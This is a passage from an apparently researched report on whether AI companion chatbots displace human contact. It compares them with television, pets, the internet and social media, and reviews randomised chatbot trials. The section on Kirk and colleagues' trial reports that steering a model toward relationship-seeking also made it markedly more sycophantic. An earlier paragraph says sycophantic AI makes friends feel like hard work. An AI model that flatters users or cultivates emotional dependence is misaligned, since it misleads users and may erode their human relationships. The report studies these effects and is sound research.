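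Households also differ from the average. Adults whose youngest child is under six spend 22% of their leisure socialising, so 80 minutes with a companion would displace 17 minutes of it rather than nine. The survey's "socialising" category also leaves out some human contact. It covers only face-to-face socialising as a main activity, so a couple watching a film together counts as television, and dinner with friends may count as eating. Calls, texts and letters are a separate category of about 11 minutes a day, and including them raises the ratio to 0.14.

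There is little direct evidence on which activities people give up to spend time with companions. Apptopia found that Netflix users' average time on Netflix fell from about 50 minutes a day to about 30 in the two months after they downloaded Character.AI. That fits the idea that companions mostly replace other entertainment, but there was no comparison group, and people may download a new app because they are already bored with the old one. Even if Character.AI caused the whole drop, 20 minutes is less than a seventh of the time Apptopia says people spend on Character.AI.

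Losses of this size would barely show in national figures. If the 4% of American adults who told Pew they use chatbots for companionship each lost nine minutes of socialising a day, the national average would fall by about 20 seconds. By comparison, *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Americans' daily socialising fell from 45 to 35 minutes over 20 years, and from an hour to 35 minutes among those aged 15 to 24.

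### Routes that don't depend on a budget

A companion could reduce human contact by relieving the loneliness that leads people to seek company, even if it took up none of their time. If ten minutes with a chatbot makes an evening feel less lonely, the user may not call anyone and may spend the other three hours watching television. Media researchers have long studied a similar idea, called social surrogacy. By this route, the companions that relieve loneliness best would reduce human contact the most.

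But a good chat could just as well increase human contact. Low mood makes people withdraw, and someone who feels calmer may find it easier to answer a friend's message. Both routes start with the user feeling better, so a trial that finds less loneliness after a chat can't show which one followed unless it also records what people do next. Both may be real. The better mood may matter more for someone who was too low to call a friend, and the relief may matter more for someone who was about to call and no longer feels the need.

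Companions may also remove occasions for people to ask each other for help. In the survey behind Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 67% of companion users had asked a bot about health or lifestyle, 41% about money, 39% about careers or education and 31% about family. Someone who asks her brother-in-law about a mortgage may also hear about his knee operation, and he is more likely to ask her for something later. A two-minute answer from a chatbot can replace the whole call, so the displacement ratio could be far above 1. Li and colleagues note that people tend to seek support from whoever is more available, and a chatbot is more available than a relative.

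How much contact this route removes depends on whom people would otherwise have asked. Many of those questions would have gone to a search engine, and others to nobody. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026), one user finds it hard to "get people to take enough time to properly understand", and another tracks bathroom visits with AI and feels no need to discuss them with anyone. The first may be giving up on a conversation that a patient friend would have welcomed, while the second is probably sparing a friend a conversation they wouldn't want.

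Companions could also change what people expect of their friends. After weeks with a companion that is always attentive and agreeable, people may find an ordinary friend hard work. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes this effect. Developers stress instead that companions could give people practice. Anand said in PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’* that AI friends won't replace real ones and that users can take what they learn into real conversations. Rehearsing an apology might well make it easier to deliver, but because a chatbot never gets bored, it is less clear that it can teach someone to notice when a friend does.

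Several of these routes could operate in the same person, so a change in total contact won't reveal which one caused it. Their more specific predictions can help:

| Route | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Heavier use leaves fewer hours for people | Hours with people hold steady while television, work or sleep shrinks |
| Limited attention and energy | Close ties weaken, most of all in people who already have many ties | Heavy users with full social lives keep their close ties as strong as before |
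| Need for company met | People seek less company after a satisfying chat, even a short one | Loneliness falls but people make as many plans as before |
| Higher expectations | People rate their friends lower, then see them less | Weeks with a flattering companion leave those ratings unchanged |
| Lost occasions | People ask each other for help less often, even if they use the companion only briefly | Requests to people stay level, and the chatbot gets questions that would have gone to a search engine or nobody |
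| Practice | People start more conversations and handle them better, and this lasts after they stop using the companion | Confidence grows with the chatbot but not with people |
| Better mood | Contact rises in the hours after a chat that lifts the user's mood | Mood improves and contact stays the same or falls |

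## What happened with media figures, pets, television and the internet?

Long before chatbots, people grew attached to radio hosts, television characters and dogs. Critics also worried that television, and later the internet, would leave people with less time for each other. Researchers have had decades to study both, far longer than they have had with AI companions.

### One-sided bonds

A parasocial relationship is a lasting one-sided bond with a figure who does not know the person. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956, in an essay on radio and television personalities based on observation rather than experiment. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a news anchor, misses the anchor when the anchor is on vacation and may grieve when the anchor retires.

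Lonely people do not appear to make up for a lack of friends by forming more bonds with media figures. Rubin, Perse and Powell (1985), in *Loneliness, Parasocial Interaction, and Local Television News Viewing*, surveyed 329 people and found that lonelier people talked less with others but did not report stronger bonds with newscasters. Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, pooled 120 studies from four decades and also found no significant link between social deficiencies and parasocial relationships. They consider this consistent with the view that such bonds extend a person's social life rather than substitute for it.

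Passing social needs may matter more than lasting loneliness. Stein and colleagues note in *Feeling better* that the same meta-analysis found a strong association between exposure to media characters and more immediate social needs. Someone with plenty of friends can still want company on an evening when none of them is free.

The lack of a link between loneliness and these bonds doesn't rule out displacement. If lonely people turned to television characters and felt less lonely, the two effects could cancel out in a survey. People with full social lives may form these bonds as readily as anyone else, and they have more human contact to lose.

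### Can a favourite programme stand in for company?

*Social surrogacy* (Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, 2009) proposed that bonds with characters in a favourite programme can provide the experience of belonging. The University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) describes the paper's four studies. In the first, 701 undergraduates reported turning to favourite programmes when they felt lonely, and feeling less lonely while watching. According to *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities* (Gabriel, Valenti and Young, 2016), this wasn't true of watching whatever happened to be on, so distraction alone is unlikely to explain it.

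The other three studies were experiments. In one, 102 undergraduates wrote essays, some of which were meant to arouse their need to belong. Those who wrote these essays then dwelt longer on their favourite programmes, but not on other programmes. In another experiment, with 116 people, recalling a conflict with someone close made participants feel rejected and lowered their mood and self-esteem. These effects disappeared among those who then wrote about a favourite programme, but not among those who wrote about whatever was on television. In the last, 222 people wrote for ten minutes about a favourite programme and about either filler television or an academic achievement, then described aloud what they had written. They expressed less loneliness when describing the favourite programme.

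These experiments measured feelings over a few minutes, and the participants wrote about television rather than watching it. None of the experiments recorded whether people later sought less company. The researchers also left open whether a programme fulfils the need to belong or merely suppresses it. Gabriel and colleagues draw a parallel with people using coca leaves to suppress their appetite when food was scarce. The leaves make people feel less hungry but leave them no better fed. If favourite programmes work the same way, a viewer could feel less lonely while her friendships weakened.

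A later test with video games found no benefit. *Study 2* of a dissertation by Sunami asked players to write about a time when someone close had rejected them. One group then wrote about a role-playing game with characters and a story, and the other about a game without them, such as Tetris. Among the 359 people analyzed, belonging averaged 6.37 in the role-playing group and 6.27 in the other, a difference of 0.05 SD. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.23 SD, which excludes even a fairly modest benefit of 0.35 SD.

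But there may have been no hurt left to repair, because people in the Tetris-type group reported no less belonging after the two essays than before them. Either the rejection essay had not hurt them or the hurt had already passed. The result therefore weakens the case for social surrogacy only a little, but it shows how much these short experiments depend on making people feel rejected.

Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024), in *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*, compared one-sided bonds with human relationships directly. They asked 1,688 people to name someone close to them, an acquaintance, a YouTube creator they felt they knew well and one they didn't. Participants rated how well each could meet emotional needs, such as cheering them up when they were sad. They rated close friends and family highest, followed by the familiar YouTuber,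 the acquaintance and the unfamiliar YouTuber.

Ten YouTubers had recruited these participants through their videos, so the sample probably favoured keen fans. However, the ranking was the same among 501 British and American adults recruited through Prolific, including those who rated a celebrity or fictional character instead of a YouTuber. Strong one-sided bonds are also common. In the screening survey for the second study, 52% of 1,087 people said they had at least one.

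A third study, with 896 people, tested whether a rejection makes people see their favourite YouTuber as more responsive to their needs. On average it didn't. It did among people with high self-esteem, but the effect was small and the researchers had not predicted its direction.

These ratings show what people believe a YouTuber does for them, which may differ from what the YouTuber actually does. If the beliefs are right, one-sided bonds are more likely to compete with acquaintances than with close friends. Even that is uncertain, because people rated each relationship separately rather than choosing how to spend an evening. Lotun and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which researchers would exclude people socially, let them interact with a close friend, an acquaintance, a media figure or nobody, and then measure how well the interaction met their needs.

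### Pets

Unlike a television character, a pet responds to its owner. McConnell, Folmsbee and Aldstadt (2025) report in *Furry Friends* that more than 75% of dog and cat owners see their pets as members of the family.

In 2011, Allen McConnell and his colleagues tested whether pets make up for poor human relationships or add to good ones. They found no sign that people with less human support relied more on their pets, as would be expected if pets made up for poor relationships. Owners said that their pets gave them as much support as parents or siblings, and that only best friends gave more. Owners who got more support from their pets were less depressed and less lonely, even after the researchers adjusted for human support.

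Pets seem to supplement human relationships, but the evidence is only correlational. The researchers didn't follow people before and after they got a pet, so they couldn't measure whether owners then saw less of their friends.

The team also ran an experiment with 97 students who had pets. The students first rated how well their basic needs, such as belonging and self-esteem, were being met. They then spent five minutes writing about either a rejection or their morning routine, and another five minutes drawing a map, writing about their best friend or writing about their pet, before rating their needs again. Among those who recalled a rejection, the ratings fell steeply for people who drew a map. They didn't fall for people who wrote about a friend or a pet, and writing about a pet worked as well as writing about a friend.

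Like the television experiments, this shows that something other than a person can ease a passing hurt. In a 2001 study that McConnell and colleagues describe, Karen Allen and colleagues randomly assigned stockbrokers with high blood pressure to adopt a pet or not. Those who adopted one had lower blood pressure under stress. A trial like this could also test displacement directly by counting how often the participants saw their friends.

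Pets can also stimulate human relationships by bringing people together. McConnell and colleagues list social capital and matchmaking among the indirect benefits of pets. A dog also needs walks, where its owner may meet other people.

### Television

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam blamed television for part of the decline in American community life. He estimated that each extra hour of daily viewing was associated with roughly 10% less of most kinds of civic activity, such as attending public meetings.

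Heavy television viewers stay at home more and have less active social lives, but people with little to do in the evening may watch more television. The economist Benjamin Olken addressed this problem in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009) by studying villages in Java, Indonesia, where mountains block television signals in some places but not others. Villagers have little control over which signals reach them, so differences in reception are a more credible test of cause than differences in viewing habits. Where reception was better, people spent more time on television and radio and took part in fewer social activities.

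This is some of the best evidence that a medium can displace human contact. But where people already watch hours of television a day, a new medium may displace television instead.

### The internet paradox

The internet seemed at first to follow the same pattern as television. In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave computers and internet access to 93 families in Pittsburgh. Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998), in *Internet paradox*, analysed 169 people from 73 of these households during their first one to two years online. People who used the internet more went on to talk less with family at home. Their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people mostly used the internet to communicate. Newspapers seized on the result. One headline, quoted in *Impact of Internet use on the Other Side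 of the Digital Divide*, began "Sad, Lonely World".

The study had serious limits. Every family got a computer, so the researchers could only compare heavier users with lighter ones. The families also had unusually strong social ties to begin with, and few of their friends and relatives were online, so using the internet in 1995 often took time away from the people they knew.

Most of the harms later faded. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues followed up 208 members of the original families two to three years after they first went online (*Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, 2001, an early version of a paper published in 2002). Heavier use, which had been associated with rising depression in the first period, was associated with falling depression in the second. The link with loneliness disappeared, and only the link with greater stress remained.

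The researchers then recruited 446 people from 216 Pittsburgh households that had recently bought a computer or a television. They tried to run an experiment by giving free internet access to a random half of the computer buyers and $225 to the other half. The experiment failed because 84% of those given money had gone online anyway within six months, compared with 94% of those given free access. The researchers compared heavier and lighter users instead.

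Over the year, the sample as a whole cut back on only one home activity, television. People who used the internet more also had larger increases in the size of their social circles and in face-to-face time with family and friends. This looks more like stimulation than displacement, although people whose social lives were already growing may have had more reason to go online.

The average combined opposite results for extraverts and introverts. Extraverts who used the internet more tended to be less lonely and have higher self-esteem, while introverts who used it more tended to be lonelier and have lower self-esteem. The researchers had proposed two rival predictions. Either sociable people would gain most, because they would use the internet to reach others, or isolated people would, because it would give them something they lacked. The results favoured the first. If the same pattern holds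 for AI companions, sociable people would benefit most and more withdrawn people would be worse off.

### Messaging and social media

*Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2009) reviewed a decade of work. Several studies in the 1990s had found harm, while more recent ones tended to find the opposite. One likely reason is that teenagers' friends had also come online.

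*Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2007) tested whether online communication affects teenagers' well-being by displacing time with friends or by stimulating it. A survey of 1,210 Dutch 10- to 17-year-olds supported stimulation. Teenagers who used instant messaging more spent more time with their friends and had better friendships, which in turn went with higher well-being. The survey found no such benefit for public chatrooms, where teenagers more often talked to strangers.

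The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that teenagers with more friends had more people to message. Still, the contrast between messaging and chatrooms suggests that the benefit depended on whom teenagers were talking to rather than simply on typing to someone.

Text chat with a stranger may still lift a person's mood. *In defense of the internet* (2002) found that participants were less lonely and depressed after five chat sessions with an anonymous partner. The study had no comparison group, so they might have improved anyway, and it measured feelings rather than time with friends.

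In *Two Tests of Social Displacement Through Social Media Use* (2019), Jeffrey Hall, Michael Kearney and Chong Xing measured whether people who used social media had less direct contact with others. They first analysed a survey that followed 2,774 Americans from 2009 to 2011, when social media was spreading quickly. Taking up social media did not lead to a fall in direct contact. They then messaged 116 people five times a day for five days to ask what they were doing and with whom. Using social media at one point in the day did not predict less face-to-face time with close friends and family later.

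The first test covers years but could miss small changes that the second, which lasted only five days, would detect. Participants in both tests chose how much to use social media, so an unmeasured factor could still have masked some displacement.

### Giving up Facebook

Deactivation experiments deal with that problem. In the best known, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 61% would do it for less than $102. The researchers randomly assigned these people either to deactivate for pay or to carry on as usual.

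Deactivating Facebook freed up an average of 60 minutes a day. People also spent less time on other social media. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, so Facebook had been displacing both.

Participants reported how their time on these activities compared with usual, not how many minutes they spent, so their answers can't be used to calculate a displacement ratio. The ratio was probably well below 1, since the freed hour was divided between company and other activities. Participants also knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to see more of their friends.

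Well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, with the clearest gains in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Loneliness showed no clear change within four weeks, even though participants spent more time with friends.

Larger experiments before the 2020 election found similar but smaller effects on mood. Allcott and colleagues compared people who gave up Facebook for six weeks with people who gave it up for only the first week. The longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 SD. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04 SD.

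Allcott's 2018 study and Hall's tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Hall and his colleagues looked at ordinary ups and downs in use, while Allcott's participants gave up Facebook for a month. People who scroll for ten minutes in a queue may lose no time with friends, but a free hour every day gives them time to arrange a dinner. Because Allcott and his colleagues randomised who gave up Facebook, their study is the stronger evidence on cause. But it excluded the 39% of users who wanted more money to quit, and they may be the people for whom Facebook mattered most.

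### What carries over to AI companions

A companion shares some features with each of these earlier cases, but none of them has the same combination:

| | Responds to the person | Remembers the person | Puts the person in touch with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television character | No | No | Only through other viewers |
| Pet | Yes, but not in words | Yes, in a limited way | Sometimes, for instance on walks |
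| Messaging and social media | Yes, because people reply | Yes, because friends do | Yes |
| AI companion | Yes | Often | Not by itself |

The findings on comfort probably carry over to AI companions. People felt better after writing about a television programme that had never responded to them, so a companion shouldn't need to understand someone to make them feel less alone. The pet research suggests that the comfort may come from seeing the companion as considerate. In an experiment described by McConnell and colleagues, owners wrote about a time when their pet had acted either like a family member or like an animal. Those in the first group saw their pets as more sympathetic and considerate, and this accounted for their greater sense that their needs were being met. A chatbot is much easier to see as considerate than a pet is, because it can ask how a job interview went.

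A companion's comfort may also last longer than a media figure's. Lotun and colleagues note that a film character can cheer someone up with the same joke only so many times, and that a media figure can't notice when a person is in a downward spiral and change its approach. A companion can produce new jokes and adjust its tone, although it may adjust badly. But a company can change or withdraw a companion, whereas a viewer can rewatch an old series for as long as she likes.

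The reassuring evidence on pets applies less well to AI companions. A dog can't discuss a mortgage or help someone decide whether to leave a job, so its owner still needs people for these conversations. An AI companion can discuss both at any hour. Two things are more likely to displace each other when they serve the same purpose, and an AI companion does much more of what a friend does than a dog or a television character can.

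Much of the optimism about the internet doesn't carry over to companions either. The harms in Pittsburgh may have faded because people's friends and relatives also came online, so people could spend their computer time with them. That can't happen with companions, because a user gets no closer to her friends if they all take up companions too. Valkenburg and Peter's result for messaging has the same limit, because teenagers were using it to talk to friends. A companion is more like the strangers in public chatrooms, who brought no such benefit. The exception is when a companion helps someone contact a friend, for instance by drafting a difficult message.

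The harms may also have faded for a reason that does apply to companions. New users may have spent too long online at first and then cut back. Kiesler and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of users' growing experience from those of changes in the internet itself. If experience was the main reason, early studies of companions could exaggerate the harm, just as the 1998 study may have done.

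The Facebook experiments are harder to apply to AI companions. People who give up Facebook lose a way of talking to friends and hearing about parties, which could reduce the time they spend with those friends. Giving up a companion doesn't cut off any human contact, so it might add more time with people for each minute freed. But people who miss their friends on Facebook have a reason to see them in person, a reason that people who give up a companion don't have. We can't tell from the social media data which effect is larger. Researchers have begun to run deactivation experiments on ChatGPT instead.

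The evidence on how people spend their time is the most useful for understanding AI companions. Home internet users in Pittsburgh gave up time watching television, and people who left Facebook spent more time watching television as well as seeing friends. Both findings suggest that much of the time people spend with an AI companion will come from other screens, but evidence from the spread of television in Java shows that this depends on what people were doing before.

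### Is a relationship with a chatbot parasocial?

Researchers often call bonds with chatbots "parasocial", a term the Cambridge Dictionary chose as its word of the year in 2025, with a definition that covers artificial intelligence. *Loneliness to consumption intention* treats companion apps as a further extension of parasocial interaction. It suggests that because the characters respond in real time and tailor their replies to the user, people may feel more strongly that the relationship is mutual.

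The objection is that a chatbot replies, which removes what made these relationships parasocial. Horton and Wohl described an interaction that was one-sided, controlled by the performer and unable to develop through both parties' efforts. A newsreader says the same words whether or not a particular viewer is watching, while a chatbot's next sentence depends on what the user has just written and, if it has a memory, on what she wrote last month. Lotun and colleagues likewise treat the inability to respond and adapt as a basic limit of parasocial relationships, and an AI companion doesn't have that limit.

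Defenders of the word can answer that the relationship is still one-sided where it matters. The user and the chatbot communicate with each other, but neither has the obligations of a friend. The user may worry about the chatbot, but it has no bad days she must hear about and no other friends she must get along with. Whether it could care about her in return depends on whether it has feelings, which is unsettled.

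Calling companions parasocial matters because it invites people to apply findings about television to them. *Loneliness to consumption intention* cites a finding that lonelier audiences rely more on parasocial relationships, whereas Tukachinsky and colleagues found no significant link between the two across four decades of research. We can't predict from either result who will become attached to a chatbot. In the Gallup survey of 16 countries, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, which one would not predict from the research on television characters.

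## What happens when people are assigned to talk to a chatbot?

Researchers have run trials of 15 minutes to four weeks in which they decide who talks to a chatbot. The shortest trials have the most hopeful results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) found that chatting with an AI companion reduced people's loneliness immediately afterward about as much as chatting with another person did.

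### Relief in a quarter of an hour

The researchers first looked at app reviews. About 20% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika's average rating was 4.7 stars in the reviews that mentioned loneliness and 4.0 in the rest. But satisfied users may be more likely to write reviews, so the researchers then ran experiments.

In the first, they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Participants rated how lonely they felt on a 100-point scale before and after.

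| How people spent the 15 minutes | Number analysed | Loneliness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

Chatting with the AI and chatting with a person had almost the same measured effect, but the groups were small. The reported averages and test statistics imply that a chat with a person could have been about 7 points better than a chat with the AI or about 6 points worse, and either difference would be about as large as the effect itself. The advantage over YouTube is also uncertain, at 3.7 points with a 95% interval from about −1 to 8. The human partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the experiment can't show how a chatbot compares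 with a friend.

The results for the third group, who chatted with an AI presented as a person, are the hardest to interpret because the researchers excluded the 63% who realized it was an AI. The remaining 32 people were no longer a random sample, and they may have enjoyed the conversation more than those who grew suspicious.

In the next experiment, some people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week with a companion that ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. Others only reported their loneliness once a day. Among the 314 people who completed the week with the chatbot, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 SD. Loneliness was lower after chatting on all seven days, with the largest drop on the first. After chatting, people were about 5.5 points less lonely than the 362 in the comparison group.

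The relief seems to have worn off by the next day. If people averaged 30.7 after a chat and the comparison group was 5.5 points higher, the comparison group averaged about 36, which is almost exactly where the chatbot users started each session. Loneliness fell gradually over the week, but in both groups, and the researchers suggested that participants may have found the daily check-ins caring.

Two features of the week-long experiment may have exaggerated the chatbot's benefits. Participants answered the same questions about loneliness twice within about 20 minutes, with a friendly chatbot in between, so many could guess what the researchers expected. Also, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the others, and people who got nothing from the chats had more reason to leave.

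De Freitas and colleagues also found that the chats helped partly because of the chatbot's conversational ability, but more because people felt heard, meaning listened to and understood. A further study found that neither distraction nor talking about oneself was enough to explain the relief. This matters for displacement because being heard is one of the main things people want from a friend, whereas a chatbot that only distracted people would compete mostly with entertainment such as television.

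### A fellow student or a chatbot

Talking with a chatbot for 15 minutes may help people as much as talking with a stranger, but the effects may differ over a longer period. In a 2026 trial, Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-term university students to spend two weeks talking with a randomly chosen fellow student, talking with a supportive chatbot, or writing a one-line journal. Only those paired with a fellow student became less lonely.

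The journal group is a necessary comparison because new students may become less lonely anyway as they settle in. If kind words were all that mattered, the comparison between the chatbot and fellow students should have favoured the chatbot, which was meant to be supportive, while the students were not chosen for warmth or shared interests. But another student can also suggest lunch, introduce a friend or turn up at the same lecture. The human partner in the 15-minute experiment could do none of this because contact ended with the session.

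The result gives some idea of what people could lose if chatbots displace human contact. A new student who spends an evening with a chatbot instead of with someone from her course may lose more than a pleasant conversation. The trial doesn't show how often students make that swap, because the researchers chose the activity for them. It also studied students at a time of life when most people around them are looking for friends, and talking to a random stranger may do less for a 50-year-old in a settled town.

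### Three weeks of Replika or Wordle

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a commercial AI companion, or to play word games that didn't involve AI, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof and averaged 6.6 days a week. Of the 183, 155 finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

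The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, measured with 18 questions on topics such as belonging to a community. They also didn't differ in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But the trial could easily have missed a small effect. If Replika had changed loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, a simple comparison of 78 people with 77 would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

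The groups did differ in their desire for company, support or someone to talk to, the one outcome where a difference appeared. On days 7 and 14, Replika users reported a stronger desire, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for the word-game players. The two groups' scores were similar at the start and again by day 21.

This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that companions reduce human contact by satisfying people's need for company. If they did, the Replika users should have wanted company less. But Guingrich and Graziano made 18 comparisons between the groups, covering five outcomes at three or four points in time, and about one would be significant by chance even if Replika had no effect. People who want company also don't always seek it, and the trial didn't record whom participants saw.

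Participants' own accounts varied more than the averages suggest. People who saw Replika as more humanlike, for instance as having feelings or consciousness, reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52), and these effects were mostly positive. They had tended to want company more on day 1 but had not been lonelier. Guingrich and Graziano concluded that a desire to connect leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, which in turn makes the chats affect how they interact with other people.

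That may be right, but the researchers didn't randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Someone who enjoyed the chats might rate both the chatbot and its effects highly. The word-game players showed a weaker version of the same pattern (0.33), although playing Wordle is unlikely to affect family relationships. The benefits people reported also didn't appear in the more detailed social health questionnaire, where scores had no significant link with how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

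### Heavy users inside a trial

The four-week trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT was much larger, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

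In the latest version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Fang and colleagues did report effects in the first version, released in March 2025, so older accounts of the trial may describe differences that the researchers no longer report.

All nine combinations involved a chatbot, so the trial shows that they had similar effects, but not what those effects were. All nine could have reduced socialising by the same amount, or increased it. Fang cautioned that the trial had no group without chatbots and didn't control how long people used them, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

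The trial's better-known result is that participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. This is only a correlation, even though the trial was randomised, because participants decided how long to chat beyond the daily minimum.

If someone's flatmate moves out in the second week, for instance, she may see fewer people and also use the chatbot more to fill her evenings. Adjusting for how much she socialised at the start of the study wouldn't correct for this, because the flatmate left later.

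Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for sixty. They could also test it indirectly if the engaging voice had led people to chat for twice as long as text did, by comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, whatever each person chose to do. Less socialising in the voice group would then be evidence of displacement, as long as the voice didn't affect people's social lives in any other way. But socialising didn't differ significantly between the assigned groups, so the trial doesn't provide this evidence either.

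### Turning the warmth up and down

Commercial chatbots differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to know what people become attached to. Kirk and colleagues isolated relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a chatbot invites a bond by joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have had life experiences, gradually revealing more about itself or showing investment in the user. Their four-week trial with 2,028 British adults used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in which the researchers could turn this behaviour up or down.

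As a language model processes text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They used these to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the activations at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. A single number, λ, sets the strength:

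steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers assigned about 400 people to each of five settings of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual. They steered the model instead of giving it written instructions to be warm or cold because users can get a model to abandon such instructions. When the researchers simulated users asking for a change of manner, the instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. The steered model, tested at slightly stronger settings than in the trial, shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

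Turning up the warmth dial also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to affirm users' views whether or not those views deserved it. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some effects of a warmer chatbot may therefore come from its sycophancy. Another trial separately tested how sycophancy affects people's view of human company.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding versions. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding ones. People found the two equally helpful throughout.

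Attachment grew over the month instead of fading. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Their sadness rose with every version, and faster with the warmer ones. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was also steeper with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" without "liking", a pattern that researchers also study in addiction.

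The evidence that attachment grew is weaker than the evidence that liking fell. It depends mainly on one question, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. That looks more like a reaction to losing it than a bond that deepened week by week. Participants' behaviour also gave some evidence of attachment, as 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once. But the relationship-seeking versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones.

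Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a chatbot is too emotional or claims experiences it can't have had. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models became more relationship-seeking each year. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already approaching the most appealing setting.

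The researchers also looked for individuals at risk of dependence, and classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. But 68% of all participants wanted it more over time and 41% liked it less, so 28% would have shown both trends even if the two were unrelated. The 23% figure therefore isn't evidence of a distinct group.

The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when the relationship-seeking version was also paired with emotional conversations, as it usually is for real companion users.

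### No gain in social health, and no loss

After four weeks, relationship-seeking behaviour had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect was zero on emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 SD) and 0.04 SD on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Giving the chatbot a memory made no difference to either.

The social score combines questions about loneliness with the Lubben scale, which measures how many relatives and friends people hear from, can confide in and could call on for help. If a warmer chatbot drew people away from others within a month, this score should have fallen, but the interval extends only to an average fall of about 0.02 SD.

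However, this compares warm chatbots with cold ones. The closest thing to a group without a chatbot is the people in a separate study who had one conversation and then none for a month. Compared with them, people who discussed politics every weekday ended with emotional health 0.09 SD better, while those who discussed their feelings ended about the same. Kirk and colleagues think that people who had emotional conversations may have missed out on something better rather than been harmed. But this comparison between the two studies is only correlational.

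They also suggest that displacement may describe the risk better than addiction does, because heavy use could crowd out healthier activities. That hypothesis is reasonable, but they didn't measure what participants did with the rest of their day. The Lubben scale is also too coarse to detect small losses. Someone who cuts her weekly phone call with her brother from 40 minutes to 20 gets the same score, because she still hears from him.

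### Why daily relief may not add up

The longer trials did not find that people were less lonely after a month, even though a chatbot can make people less lonely each day. Some of the difference comes from how researchers ask about loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment, minutes after a chat. Guingrich and Graziano used a questionnaire with statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone", and people have little reason to change their answer to such a statement after ten minutes with Replika.

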